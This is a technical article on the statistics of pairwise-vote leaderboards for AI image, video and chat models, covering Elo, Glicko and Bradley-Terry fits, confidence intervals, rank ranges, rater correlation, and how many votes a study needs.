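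These drawbacks are reasonable to accept in chess. In the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, Daynauth points out that chess players' skills change over their careers and their games have a natural order, while an AI model stays the same between releases and can play many games at once. Forgetting old results makes sense for a player who has improved, but it discards useful evidence about a fixed model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry fit counts every vote equally, regardless of when it was cast.

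### Glicko and a comparison of methods

Mark Glickman introduced the Glicko system in 1995 to account for some ratings being more reliable than others. Each player has a rating and a rating deviation, which starts large and shrinks as results come in. A result against an opponent with an uncertain rating counts for less. A 400-point lead over an opponent with a well-established rating predicts a 91% win rate, as in ordinary Elo, but if the opponent's deviation is 350 points, Glicko predicts only 82%.

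Daynauth and colleagues compared these methods on two sets of votes about language models. The first was 244,978 votes from Chatbot Arena, with 954 to 30,416 per model. The second was 2,858 votes from SLAM, a small controlled study, spread almost evenly across models. They counted how often each method kept three models in order when most votes favoured the first over the second and the second over the third. They also fitted each method to 75% of the votes and measured how well it predicted the number of wins in the rest, with 1 as a perfect score.

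| Method | Triples kept in order, Chatbot Arena | Triples kept in order, SLAM | Prediction, Chatbot Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Online Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

They recommend Glicko for large, uneven sets of votes and Bradley-Terry for most others, and they advise against online Elo because its rankings change too much with K.

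Bradley-Terry's low prediction score on Chatbot Arena is questionable. Daynauth and colleagues argue that the fit overestimates very strong models because their records are lopsided, as with GPT-4 Turbo's 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But an unweighted Bradley-Terry fit reproduces every model's total wins in the votes used to fit it, and the held-back votes were a random sample of the same record. The low score may instead come from how ties or weights were handled, which could easily differ between the methods. Glicko's advantage for new models is more believable, though a publisher can get much of it by regularising the Bradley-Terry fit and showing the uncertainty of each score.

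### Ranking four outputs at once

A rater who can take in two pictures at a glance can probably take in four, so *K-Sort Arena* lets visitors rank four outputs from the same prompt or just pick the best one. Ranking all four gives six pairwise results, and picking the best gives three. The site represents each model's ability as a bell curve, updates its mean and uncertainty after each vote, and orders the leaderboard by the mean minus three times the uncertainty. A model with few votes therefore starts low and climbs as its uncertainty shrinks.

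The paper's main result is that this system converges 16.3 times faster than Elo. In a simulation with 50 imaginary models in a known order, the system needed 716 votes before its estimated ranking matched the true one and stayed there, while Elo needed 11,692.

Several changes contribute to that figure. The paper compares against a weak baseline, online Elo with random opponents, and includes no Bradley-Terry fit to the same votes. Moving from two outputs to four brought only about a twofold gain with the rest of the system unchanged. The 716 votes also contain 4,296 pairs, so the saving in pairs is 2.7-fold. Even that overstates the saving a little, because the six pairs in one ranking aren't independent. A rater who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

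The simulated votes were also much less noisy than real ones. In one experiment the stronger model always won, and in the noisy version the vote contradicted the true order 5% of the time. On a real leaderboard, raters choose the weaker of two models 20 points apart about 47% of the time. Even so, multi-way votes seem worthwhile for still images, since ten trained participants needed only modestly more effort to compare four pictures than two. They would work poorly for songs, because a listener would have to remember three tracks while playing the fourth.

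### Checking the fit against head-to-head results

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one score per generator is enough to predict win rates between generators. Comparing the predicted win rates with those from raters' votes tests this assumption directly.

*T2AV-Compass* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for video with sound, provides the data needed for such a test. Five trained raters made forced choices between outputs from five systems on 50 prompts, judging how well each clip followed the prompt and how realistic it was. The paper gives the fitted strengths, the Elo scores (with Ovi-1.1 anchored at 1500) and the win rate for every pair.

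At first sight the fit looks terrible. PixVerse-V5.5 is 305 points above Ovi-1.1, which should mean winning 85% of the time, yet it won 69.0%. Veo-3.1 is 405 points above Wan-2.6, which should mean 91%, and it won 76.5%. The explanation is in the conversion formula. Cao and colleagues use natural-scale strengths and multiply them by 400 instead of 173.7, so all their gaps are 2.3 times too large. They write that a 400-point gap implies a 90.9% win rate, but on the scale they printed it implies 73.1%. The strengths themselves predict the results quite well:

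| Pair | Recorded win rate | Predicted from the printed Elo gap | Predicted from the strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixVerse-V5.5 over Ovi-1.1 | 69.0% | 85.3% | 68.2% |
| Veo-3.1 over Wan-2.6 | 76.5% | 91.1% | 73.3% |
| Wan-2.6 over PixVerse-V5.5 | 77.3% | 90.8% | 73.0% |
| Veo-3.1 over PixVerse-V5.5 | 85.4% | 99.0% | 88.1% |
| Ovi-1.1 over JavisDiT | 94.4% | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Veo-3.1 over JavisDiT | 98.4% | above 99.9% | 99.8% |

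Across all ten pairs, the win rates predicted from the strengths differ from the recorded rates by 1.7 percentage points on average and 4.3 at most. Each pair had at most about 200 judgments, so chance could account for errors of about three points. With the right factor, Veo-3.1 would score 1981 instead of 2607, and the gap between the top and bottom systems would be 1,041 points instead of 2,398. The order of the systems is the same either way. Readers can run the same check on any leaderboard that publishes head-to-head results.

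### How one number can fail

The remaining errors in the table are small, but they follow a pattern that also appears in the three-model example. Veo-3.1's lead over Wan-2.6 and Wan-2.6's lead over PixVerse-V5.5, each calculated from its own win rate, add up to 418 points, but the direct comparison of Veo-3.1 with PixVerse-V5.5 gives a lead of only 307. Part of the difference is probably chance, but a mixture of easy and hard prompts produces the same effect.

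Suppose A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200 on half of the prompts, while raters can't tell the three apart on the other half. Overall, A then beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time, and each win rate corresponds to a lead of about 92 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should therefore lead C by 185 points, but A beats C only 70.5% of the time, a lead of 151. The model fits each half exactly but not the combined results, because the random votes on the second half shrink large leads proportionally more than small ones.

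Occasional careless votes would have a similar effect when two models differ greatly in strength. JavisDiT won 1.6% of its comparisons with Veo-3.1, about six times the rate their strengths predict. If 3% of the votes were random clicks, they would explain nearly all of these wins.

A bigger failure is a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper on training AI with human preferences, traces cycles to different attributes deciding different comparisons. Suppose poster A has a beautiful picture and two misspelled words, B has a decent picture and one misspelled word, and C has a plain picture and perfect spelling. A rater who overlooks a difference of one misspelled word but not two prefers A to B and B to C because of the pictures, but prefers C to A because of the spelling.

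Conflicting tastes can do the same. Suppose a third of raters rank the models A, B, C; another third rank them B, C, A; and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. If the leaderboard had listed only A and B, A would have led by 120 points. When preferences form a cycle like this, the gap between two models can depend on which others are on the list.

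*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model to cyclic preferences. Hodge theory splits a table of pairwise gaps into a part that one score per model can explain and a cyclic part that such scores cannot. In the three-model example, the gaps around the triangle add up to a surplus of 26.8 points, or about 9 points per pair, which no set of scores could reproduce. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) survey the theory for large numbers of both competitors and comparisons.

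Evidence from chatbots suggests that cycles are minor in pooled votes. Daynauth and colleagues tested both their datasets for inconsistent triples and found no more than chance would explain. Ameli and colleagues let some pairs of chatbots have more variable results than others, which added hundreds of parameters to the model. The error on the votes used for fitting fell from 29.7 to 17.4, but on held-back votes it fell only from 27.4 to 27.1, so the extra parameters had mostly fitted noise. Nobody has published a comparable test on the big image and video leaderboards, where taste may play a larger part.

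A ranking can fit the pooled votes well and still not suit every reader. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues that a single ranking misleads when groups of users have different preferences, and its title proposes small portfolios of models instead. Splitting the votes by group is difficult because the Arena data that the paper uses doesn't identify the voters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a stricter limit, which is that pairwise votes alone can't reveal which hidden types of rater produced them, however many votes there are, whereas rankings of three or more outputs can. This is a better argument for four-way votes than faster convergence, and K-Sort Arena already collects the rankings needed for such an analysis.

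## Confidence intervals and rank ranges

The Bradley-Terry fit gives each model one score, but a second batch of votes from the same kind of raters would give slightly different scores. If a publisher repeated the vote collection many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of votes would produce.

With only two models, the interval takes a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose model A wins 550 of 1,000 votes against model B. The odds are 550 to 450, which gives A a lead of 400 × log₁₀(550/450), or 35 points. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that lead, is

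standard error = 173.7 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of votes, p is the win rate and 173.7 converts the result to Elo points. Here the standard error is 173.7 / √247.5, or 11.0 points. Chance errors exceed 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so the interval is 35 ± 22, or from 13 to 57 points. In win rates, that is 51.9% to 58.1%. A is very probably the better model, but its true lead could be anything from barely noticeable to fairly clear.

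Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, a paper on an arena for AI agents that operate computers, point out that the confidence interval is narrowest for evenly matched models, at about ±681/√n points after n votes. This gives ±68 points after 100 votes and ±22 after 1,000. Halving the width takes four times as many votes.

### Resampling the votes

For a leaderboard with dozens of models, publishers use either resampling or a formula to calculate confidence intervals. The resampling method, called the bootstrap, imitates collecting votes again by drawing at random from the recorded ones. The publisher draws as many votes as were recorded, putting each one back before the next draw, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. The publisher refits the whole leaderboard to the new set, records the scores and repeats the procedure, typically a thousand times or more. The middle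 95% of a model's scores is its interval.

In the two-model example, A would win between about 519 and 581 votes in 95% of the resampled sets. Those totals correspond to leads of 13 and 57 points, the same interval as before. The bootstrap also works when ties or uneven weights complicate the fit, because every resample is fitted the same way as the real votes.

The drawback of the bootstrap is that every resample needs another fit. Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* describes cutting the time for the site's calculation, including the bootstrap, from 19 minutes to 8 seconds. One of the tricks was to sample the number of times each result occurs instead of sampling individual votes, since votes with the same pair and outcome are interchangeable.

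### Calculating the interval from the curvature

The formula uses the shape of the likelihood around its peak, the best fit. With 1,000 votes the peak is sharp, and assuming a true lead of 13 points instead of 35 makes the observed votes about seven times less probable. With 55 wins in 100 votes, the same change makes them only about 17% less probable, so 100 votes are too few to rule out the smaller lead.

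The curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak measures this sharpness. For two models, it equals n × p × (1 − p), the quantity under the square root above. For many models, it is a matrix with a row and a column for each model. Inverting the matrix gives the standard error of every score and every gap, so the publisher has to fit the leaderboard only once.

The plain version of this formula assumes that votes scatter around the fitted win rates as coin flips with those odds would, which isn't true when there are ties. Suppose A wins 400 comparisons, loses 300 and ties 300. Counting ties as half wins gives A a score of 550 out of 1,000, so its rating lead is still 35 points. But each tie counts as 0.5, which is close to the expected 0.55, so the results vary less than wins and losses alone would. The robust version of the formula uses the scatter measured in the votes and gives an interval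 of ±18 points instead of ±22. Statisticians call it the sandwich estimator because the measured scatter goes between two copies of the inverted curvature table. It also remains valid when the Bradley-Terry model is only an approximation.

Chiang and colleagues compared bootstrap and sandwich intervals on 213,576 Chatbot Arena votes and found them nearly identical. Sandwich intervals were somewhat wider in small samples but more stable, and they were narrower in large ones, so the researchers chose them. The public leaderboard still used the bootstrap until July 2025, when Arena switched to a closed-form interval, which is calculated directly from an equation. Arena said it switched to reduce computation and reported that the closed-form and bootstrap intervals agreed closely.

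In the sample output of LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124.07 and a variance (the squared standard error) of 10.85. The standard error is therefore 3.29, and 1.96 times that is 6.46, which gives the printed interval of 1117.61 to 1130.53.

Models with many votes can have wider intervals than the two-model formula, 681/√n, predicts. On the text-to-image board that Arena published in mid-November 2026, MAI-Image-2.7 had 3,082 votes and an interval of ±12, which matches the formula. A Google model with 893,713 votes had an interval of ±2, while the formula predicts ±0.7. Part of the difference probably comes from Arena's reweighting, which gives votes on rare pairs more influence. Arena introduced the current form of reweighting in the same update as the closed-form intervals and warned that the reweighting would widen the intervals. Comparisons against much weaker models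 also add little information.

### The anchor problem

The choice of anchor changes none of the gaps, but it does change the printed intervals. For the earlier example of models A, B and C, with 100 votes on each pair, the curvature formula gives these results:

| | B fixed at 1000 | Average fixed at 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1063 ± 58 | 1088 ± 35 |
| B | 1000, no interval | 1025 ± 34 |
| C | 862 ± 60 | 887 ± 36 |
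| Gap between A and B | 63 ± 58 | 63 ± 58 |

When B is the anchor, its score is 1000 by definition, so it has no interval. The uncertainty about B's quality is now part of the intervals for A and C, which are intervals for their gaps from B.

A publisher can also leave this uncertainty out. Suppose raters compare a new model, N, only with A. N wins 550 of 1,000 votes, so its lead over A is 35 ± 22. Adding this lead to A's score of 1063 gives 1098 ± 22, but that interval omits the ±58 uncertainty in A's lead over the anchor. The two errors are independent, so their squares add, and the correct interval is 1098 ± √(22² + 58²), or 1098 ± 62.

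In 2026 Artificial Analysis changed its statistical method for image and video rankings so that each model's interval includes the uncertainty in every other model's rating. The change should matter most for a model that has mainly been compared with models that have few votes. If a model has been compared with many well-tested models, most of the errors in their ratings average out. The anchor's error doesn't average out because it affects every score equally, so the anchor needs plenty of votes.

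Kovuru and Jannu center the scores on the average of the models with at least 30 comparisons, not on an anchor model. The 30-comparison minimum keeps a new model's unreliable first score from shifting the others. Kovuru and Jannu also warn that because votes determine only the gaps between scores, a calculation that doesn't remove the unknown overall level can produce intervals thousands of points wide.

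### Votes from the same rater or prompt

All the intervals so far assume that votes are independent, but votes from the same person aren't. A rater who likes saturated colors will repeatedly favor the model that produces them, so 20 votes from that rater contain less information than one vote each from 20 people.

The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures how alike votes from the same rater are. It is the share of the total variation in votes that comes from differences between raters. If each rater casts B votes, the variance of the result is larger than for independent votes by a factor that statisticians call the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, which Leslie Kish published in 1965:

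design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

The interval widens by the square root of the design effect. Suppose the 1,000 votes on A and B came from 50 raters who cast 20 votes each, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is then 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.95, and its square root is 1.40. The 1,000 votes give about as much information as 513 independent votes. The interval grows from ±22 to ±30 points, so the range for A's lead is now 5 to 65 points.

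A correlation of ρ = 0.05 is modest. It means the raters' individual chances of preferring A vary around 55% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so many would choose A between 44% and 66% of the time. If ρ were 0.10, the interval would be ±37, and the votes could no longer establish that A is better.

Resampling raters instead of votes fixes this. In the example, the publisher would draw 50 raters at random, with replacement, and use all 20 votes of each rater drawn. Some resamples would contain three copies of a rater who loves saturated colors and others none, so the scores would vary more and the interval would widen. The same method works for prompts. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of language models' research ideas, grouped its 1,200 comparisons into 200 sets, and the comparisons in each set shared the same background papers and four proposals. Resampling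 whole sets instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, depending on the model. The four models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples.

The robust formula has an equivalent version, in which Kovuru and Jannu add up each rater's deviations from the fitted win rates before measuring the scatter, so that a rater's consistent leaning counts as one large deviation rather than many small ones. The method needs more raters than models. If three people had cast all 211 votes in their five-system example, Kovuru and Jannu would publish no interval, which is better than one that is far too narrow.

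Many studies of generators have very few raters. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video models, collected 2,696 votes from seven people on the 15 possible pairs of six models, and its bootstrap resamples individual votes. If the seven people shared the work evenly, each cast about 26 votes per pair, and a ρ of 0.05 would make the true intervals about 1.5 times as wide as the published ones. *Video2World* resamples its 39 source videos and states that these intervals apply to its particular group of three raters. A different group might rank the agents differently.

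A reliable interval needs enough resamples as well as the right grouping. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which measures how well AI agents do freelance projects, sensibly resamples by project but draws only 100 resamples. Each end of a 95% interval then depends on the two or three most extreme results on that side and would move noticeably in a second run.

Dependence between votes is a smaller problem on open arenas, at least when it comes from shared prompts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recalculated the standard errors for every pair of models in its Arena data while allowing votes on the same prompt to be correlated. The errors hardly changed, with a median ratio of 1.000, because visitors rarely reuse a prompt. The test didn't account for correlation between votes by the same person. At a ρ of 0.05, that correlation would widen the intervals by only about 4% if people averaged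 fewer than three votes each, as they did in Chatbot Arena's first months, but a small group of very active voters would raise that figure.

Votes are more likely to be correlated in panels with fixed prompts, because the same raters return and each model's single image for a prompt appears in many comparisons. Artificial Analysis says that its intervals treat votes as independent and may therefore be "slightly narrow". Whether they are only slightly narrow depends on the number of votes per rater, but Artificial Analysis describes its evaluators only as "a large pool". The company could also publish intervals computed by resampling raters and, separately, by resampling prompts.

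### From scores to ranks

Readers usually care about a model's position, which has its own uncertainty. In November 2025 Arena began printing a rank range beside each model's rank. For a model M, the formulas are:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower end is above M's upper end

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper end is above M's lower end

A model's best rank assumes that its score is at the top of its interval and that every other model's score is at the bottom of its own. The worst rank assumes the reverse. On the mid-November board, MAI-Image-2.7 was fourth with a score of 1387 ± 12, an interval from 1375 to 1399. Two models had intervals entirely above 1399, so its best rank was third. Five models, including those two, had intervals that extended above 1375, so its worst rank was sixth.

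A model's rank range depends on how many other models have similar scores. The leader had a range of 1 to 1 with 68,073 votes. An OpenAI model had 265,804 votes and an interval of only ±3, but its range was 50 to 58 because many models had scores close to 1115.

Arena calls two models tied if their rank ranges overlap, which is too generous. The third and fifth models on the same board scored 1400 ± 5 and 1382 ± 4, so their confidence intervals didn't overlap. They still count as tied because their rank ranges, 2 to 4 and 4 to 6, both include fourth place, although the two models couldn't both be fourth at once.

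A rank depends on all the scores at once, but if 86 models each have a 95% interval, about four of the intervals will miss the true score. Chiang and colleagues point out that a strict guarantee for the ranks requires wider intervals that hold for all models together. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021) worked out the theory for intervals on single ranks in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*. According to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), their procedure counts intervals above and below M much as Arena does but makes the other models' intervals slightly wider.

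Rank ranges can also be found by simulation, without counting overlapping intervals. Kovuru and Jannu draw a random score for every model from a bell curve centered on its estimate, with a spread equal to its standard error, and rank the models by these scores. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of each model's positions as its range. Since its 2026 change, Artificial Analysis has also simulated the full leaderboard for its overall image and video rankings, but its category rankings still take the range from each model's interval.

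TTS Arena's *Ranking* describes a simpler approach for speech models. The site shows each model's score but sorts the list by the lower end of the interval, so a new model can't reach the top with a few lucky wins. A model appears once it has 100 votes and is marked "Preliminary" until it has 300. Those thresholds correspond to intervals of about ±68 and ±39 by the two-model formula. The site also applies light regularisation to the fit.

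The made-up leaderboard below compares the three rules. Model P is new and has few votes, and the chance errors in the scores are independent.

| Model | Votes | Score | Interval | Rank range from overlaps | Rank range from simulation | Place by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 190 | 1120 ± 50 | 1070 to 1170 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| Q | 4,600 | 1105 ± 10 | 1095 to 1115 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
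| R | 4,600 | 1090 ± 10 | 1080 to 1100 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 |
| S | 2,100 | 1040 ± 15 | 1025 to 1055 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 | 4 |
| T | 2,100 | 1030 ± 15 | 1015 to 1045 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 | 5 |

Counting overlapping intervals puts P, Q and R in the same group. The simulation separates Q from R, because R finishes above Q in only about 2% of the simulated rankings. Sorting by the lower end of the interval puts P third, though P comes first in about 72% of the simulated rankings.

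P's third place reflects its small number of votes more than its quality. If its score stayed at 1120 as votes came in, it would pass R after about 290 votes and Q after about 740, and a reader watching the list might think the model had improved. Sorting by the lower end still makes sense for someone who must pick a model without testing it and wants to avoid a bad surprise. For most readers, a list sorted by score with a simulated range beside each model is more informative.

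### Overlapping intervals and ties

Two models can differ detectably even when their intervals overlap, as Q and R do between 1095 and 1100. For the models to be tied at a score in that range, Q's score would have to be too high and R's too low at once, which is less likely than either error alone. The standard error of the gap is √(5.1² + 5.1²), or 7.2 points, so the gap is 15 ± 14, which excludes zero. When two intervals are equally wide and the errors are independent, the intervals overlap until the gap reaches twice the half-width, but a gap of about 1.4 times the half-width is enough to tell the models apart.

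Whether two models' intervals overlap can depend on the reference point. In the three-model example, the intervals of A (1053 to 1123) and B (991 to 1059) overlap when the average score is fixed at 1000. When B's score is fixed at 1000 instead, A's interval starts at 1005, so the two don't overlap. The votes are the same in both cases, and so is the gap between A and B, 63 ± 58. Publishers could avoid this confusion by printing an interval for the gap between neighboring models.

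Simulations can also go wrong if they draw each score separately, which Kovuru and Jannu do and consider cautious. When scores are centered on the average, the errors of two models tend to go in opposite directions. Ignoring that would shrink the interval for the gap between A and B from ±58 to ±49. The difference is small on a leaderboard with dozens of models but matters in a study with five.

Overlapping intervals are also weak evidence that two models are equally good. *WorldJen* treats three video models with overlapping intervals as "a tied cluster" of comparable quality, although their scores run from 1461 to 1518. If those scores are right, raters would prefer the best of the three to the worst 58% of the time. There may be too few votes to establish this difference, but that doesn't make the models equal. To support a claim of a tie, the whole interval for the difference in scores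 should be close to zero, for instance from −5 to 5 points.

When two models are close, their order can depend on very few votes. Huang et al. (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena, so a narrow first place deserves little attention. The result doesn't mean that the intervals are wrong, because Huang et al. deliberately removed the most influential votes, whereas a bootstrap leaves votes out at random. In the Art category of Arena's image ranking on November 29, the leader was 4 points ahead of the second model, for an expected win rate of 50.6%, and the page showed no intervals.

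### Why the top score is flattered

The model at the top of a list is there partly because it is good and partly by chance. Suppose five models are equally good, each with a true score of 1000 and a standard error of 11 points. The highest of their five estimated scores will be about 1013 on average. The top model's 95% confidence interval will exclude its true score about 12% of the time instead of 5%, nearly always because the estimate is too high.

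Luck inflates the top model's score more when more models are close together and when they have fewer votes. The effect nearly disappears when one model is far ahead, because that model would come first regardless of luck. New votes correct the inflation because they are independent of the luck that put the model on top. Arena (2026) waits for at least 1,000 votes before listing a publicly released model. If it collected those votes before the release, it labels the score preliminary until enough new ones arrive. A developer that tests many unreleased variants and publishes only the best gets the same boost, which Arena estimates at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

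### Errors that no interval includes

A confidence interval reflects only chance variation in which votes were collected. If raters share a bias unrelated to quality, more votes narrow the interval around the wrong score. In votes from chat sessions it had converted into blind comparisons, Arena found that voters favored the left-hand answer and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Neither bias showed in the intervals, so Arena had to look for them separately before it could add a term for each to the fit for its text, vision, search and document boards.

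Resampling can't fix an unrepresentative set of prompts either, because it draws only from prompts that visitors or publishers supplied. If nobody asked for a floor plan, no resample will contain one. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest chatbots, and Chatbot Arena's intervals describe how precisely the site measured those people's preferences. An architecture firm's preferences could differ from theirs by much more than the interval.

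Intervals also assume that each name on the list refers to one unchanging model. Suppose a developer quietly improves a model by 40 points halfway through its 10,000 votes. Its score will be about 20 points above the old version's and 20 below the new one's, with an interval of roughly ±7 that contains neither. A change of host can have a similar effect. In August 2026 Arena updated the scores of two versions of the image generator Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image to reflect the models' own service instead of fal.ai. Dated names help where developers announce their updates. In March 2026 Arena added the date to the name of an older version of grok-imagine-image on its image editing board, and the undated name now refers to the latest version.

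## How many votes, raters and prompts a ranking needs

A confidence interval describes votes that a publisher has already collected. Someone planning a study has to work the other way, from the smallest difference worth finding to the number of votes to pay for. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Wilson Lee gives a rule for a direct test between two models:

votes needed ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the preference margin as a fraction, so a 60% win rate means a δ of 0.10 and requires 263 votes, not counting ties. With that many votes, the test has a 90% chance of detecting the difference (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two models are equally good.

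If the two models are equally good, the share of votes for one of them varies around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n, where n is the number of votes. A test at the 5% level detects a difference only when the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. A true margin of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be detected only half of the time, because the observed share is as likely to fall below the true win rate as above it. To be detected 90% of the time, the margin must be 1.28 standard errors larger, or 3.24 in total. Solving δ = 3.24 × 0.5/√n for n, where δ is the true margin from 50%, gives the rule n ≈ 2.6/δ².

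| True gap in points | Expected win rate | Votes for a direct test |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76.0% | 39 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 134 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 515 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 3,200 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 12,700 |

Halving the rating gap between two models roughly quadruples the votes needed to confirm it. Confirming the 79-point gain that Microsoft AI reported for MAI-Image-2.6 would take about 210 direct votes, while confirming the six-point gap between GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst and Flare would take about 35,000. A team that stops collecting votes when its margin of error equals the gap it expects will have too few. For a 50-point gap, that happens at about 188 votes, and the test would miss the difference half the time.

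Ties make a study longer. At the 41% tie rate of the Z-Image study, 515 usable votes take about 870 comparisons. Removing the tie button would make the study longer still if raters guessed instead, because the margin would shrink to 59% of its size and the study would need 1/0.59², or 2.9, times as many votes (about 1,480).

Lee also tries counting ties as half-wins, which raises the requirement for one low-margin case from 186 votes to 300. That figure is too high, because half-wins also reduce the variance of the scores. Accounting for this gives about 235 votes.

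### Comparing through other models

The table assumes that every vote compares the two models directly. On a leaderboard, most of each model's votes come from comparisons with other models, so the estimated gap between the two includes the errors in both scores.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the votes as an electrical network in which every vote is a wire between two models. The uncertainty about the gap between A and B depends on the resistance of the whole network between them. A thousand direct votes act as a thousand parallel wires, with a resistance of 1/1000. When each model has many votes spread across a well-connected field, the resistance is close to

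1/(A's votes) + 1/(B's votes)

If A and B have 1,000 votes each against other models, the gap between them is about as uncertain as after 500 votes comparing them directly. Each model therefore needs roughly twice the number of votes in the table, or about 1,030 for a 50-point gap and 25,400 for a 10-point gap. Lopsided comparisons add less information, so more votes are needed when they are common.

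A and B together then use four times as many votes as a direct test. Thorlund and Mills (2012), in *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis*, describe the same fourfold cost in medicine, where researchers often know two drugs only through separate trials against a placebo. If n(AC) and n(BC) are the numbers of patients in the two sets of trials, the evidence is worth

n(AC) × n(BC) / (n(AC) + n(BC))

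patients in a direct trial. Two sets of 5,000 are worth 2,500, but a split of 1,000 and 9,000 is worth only 900. A publisher adding a new model to a leaderboard should therefore spend its votes on that model, since the opponents usually have plenty already.

The fourfold increase in votes is partly offset because every vote on A also helps to place its opponent. If K closely matched models are all compared equally often, separating any chosen pair takes K − 1 times as many votes in total as one direct test. For ten models and a 50-point gap, that is 4,635 votes, or 103 per pair, compared with 23,175 for testing all 45 pairs separately. The saving depends on the Bradley-Terry model fitting well.

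The number of votes needed also depends on how the votes link the models. Fang and colleagues note that a global ranking requires a connected set of comparisons, but a few votes between two groups of models can be enough to connect them. If only 50 votes pair a site's older models with its newer ones, the rating gap between any old model and any new one is uncertain by at least about 96 points either way, even if every model has 10,000 votes.

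### How common near-ties are

Lee counts a comparison as a near-tie when the win rate is between 40% and 60%, which corresponds to a rating gap of less than about 70 points. Besides Pick-a-Pic and Chatbot Arena, Lee looks for near-ties on MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of curated questions for chatbots, and on BigCodeArena, where raters can run the programs models write.

| Votes | What a comparison is | Near-ties | Median margin of the near-ties | Votes needed by the rule |
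|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | two image models on one prompt | 710 of 5,016 (14.2%) | 4.5 points | about 1,300 |
| Chatbot Arena | two chatbots overall | 6 of 34 (17.6%) | 7.2 points | about 510 |
| MT-Bench | two chatbots overall | 3 of 15 (20%) | 3.7 points | about 1,900 |
| BigCodeArena | two models overall | 27 of 66 (41%) | 4.9 points | about 1,100 |

The study gives vote counts of about 1,600 for images and 1,364 for code, roughly a quarter more than its own rule produces for the margins it reports.

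The image figure is also rough because Lee includes every comparison with at least ten votes, and ten votes measure a margin poorly. Two equally good pictures would split their votes 7–3 or wider about a third of the time. A pair in which 65% of people prefer one picture would look like a near-tie almost half the time. Votes may also split more evenly between two image models than between two single pictures, because strong preferences on different prompts can cancel out.

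Most pairs in the chat data were easy to separate. The median margin on Chatbot Arena was 32 percentage points, which takes only 26 votes to detect. But those pairs include some very unequal chatbots, and a developer testing a new version against the last one will more often face a near-tie.

Lee argues that curated prompts make differences easier to detect. For the same pairs of chatbots, the variance in results across prompts was about 1.5 times as high on Chatbot Arena as on the curated MT-Bench. When Lee drew equal numbers of votes from both, the differences on MT-Bench were also easier to distinguish from chance.

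This evidence is weaker than it seems because nearly every Chatbot Arena prompt has only one vote for a given pair, so its win rate is either 0% or 100%, which inflates the variance. The raw margins don't favour MT-Bench either. Their median is 28.5 points, against 32.1 for Chatbot Arena, and slightly more of them are near-ties. Still, the choice of prompts matters when it changes the margin. If 15% of votes are coin flips, a study needs 38% more votes (1/0.85²).

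### Choosing where to spend votes

Lee divides prompts into types, each with its own margin, and proves that when nobody knows how the margins differ, the safest plan gives each type votes in proportion to its share of the prompts. The evidence a study collects is roughly the sum, over all types, of the number of votes on a type times its squared margin. If the margin is the same for every type, moving votes between types leaves the total unchanged. If the margins differ in unknown ways, a planner who neglects a type to save money might neglect the only one on which the models differ.

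Concentrating votes on a few prompt types helps when those types account for most of the difference between two models. Suppose model A beats model B 63% of the time on posters, which are a fifth of the prompts, and the two are equal on everything else. Putting all the votes on posters would produce five times as much evidence as spreading them evenly across the prompts.

To find such types, Lee proposes a small screening round, for example with at least 23 votes on each of ten types, and then spending the rest of the budget on the 10% to 30% of types with the largest margins. He considers this worthwhile only if those types' share of the total squared margins is more than 1.5 times their share of the types, so the top two of ten should hold more than 30%. But with 23 votes per type, even two models that are equal on all ten types would nearly always pass this check, because the top two types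 would typically hold more than half of the squared margins by chance.

Replaying old votes confirmed that the gains from screening are small. On Chatbot Arena, screening didn't improve power (the chance of detecting a difference) and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, it raised average power across 15 pairs from 6.7% to 8.1%. Even 8.1% is barely above the 5% false-alarm rate, so both plans usually failed to detect a difference.

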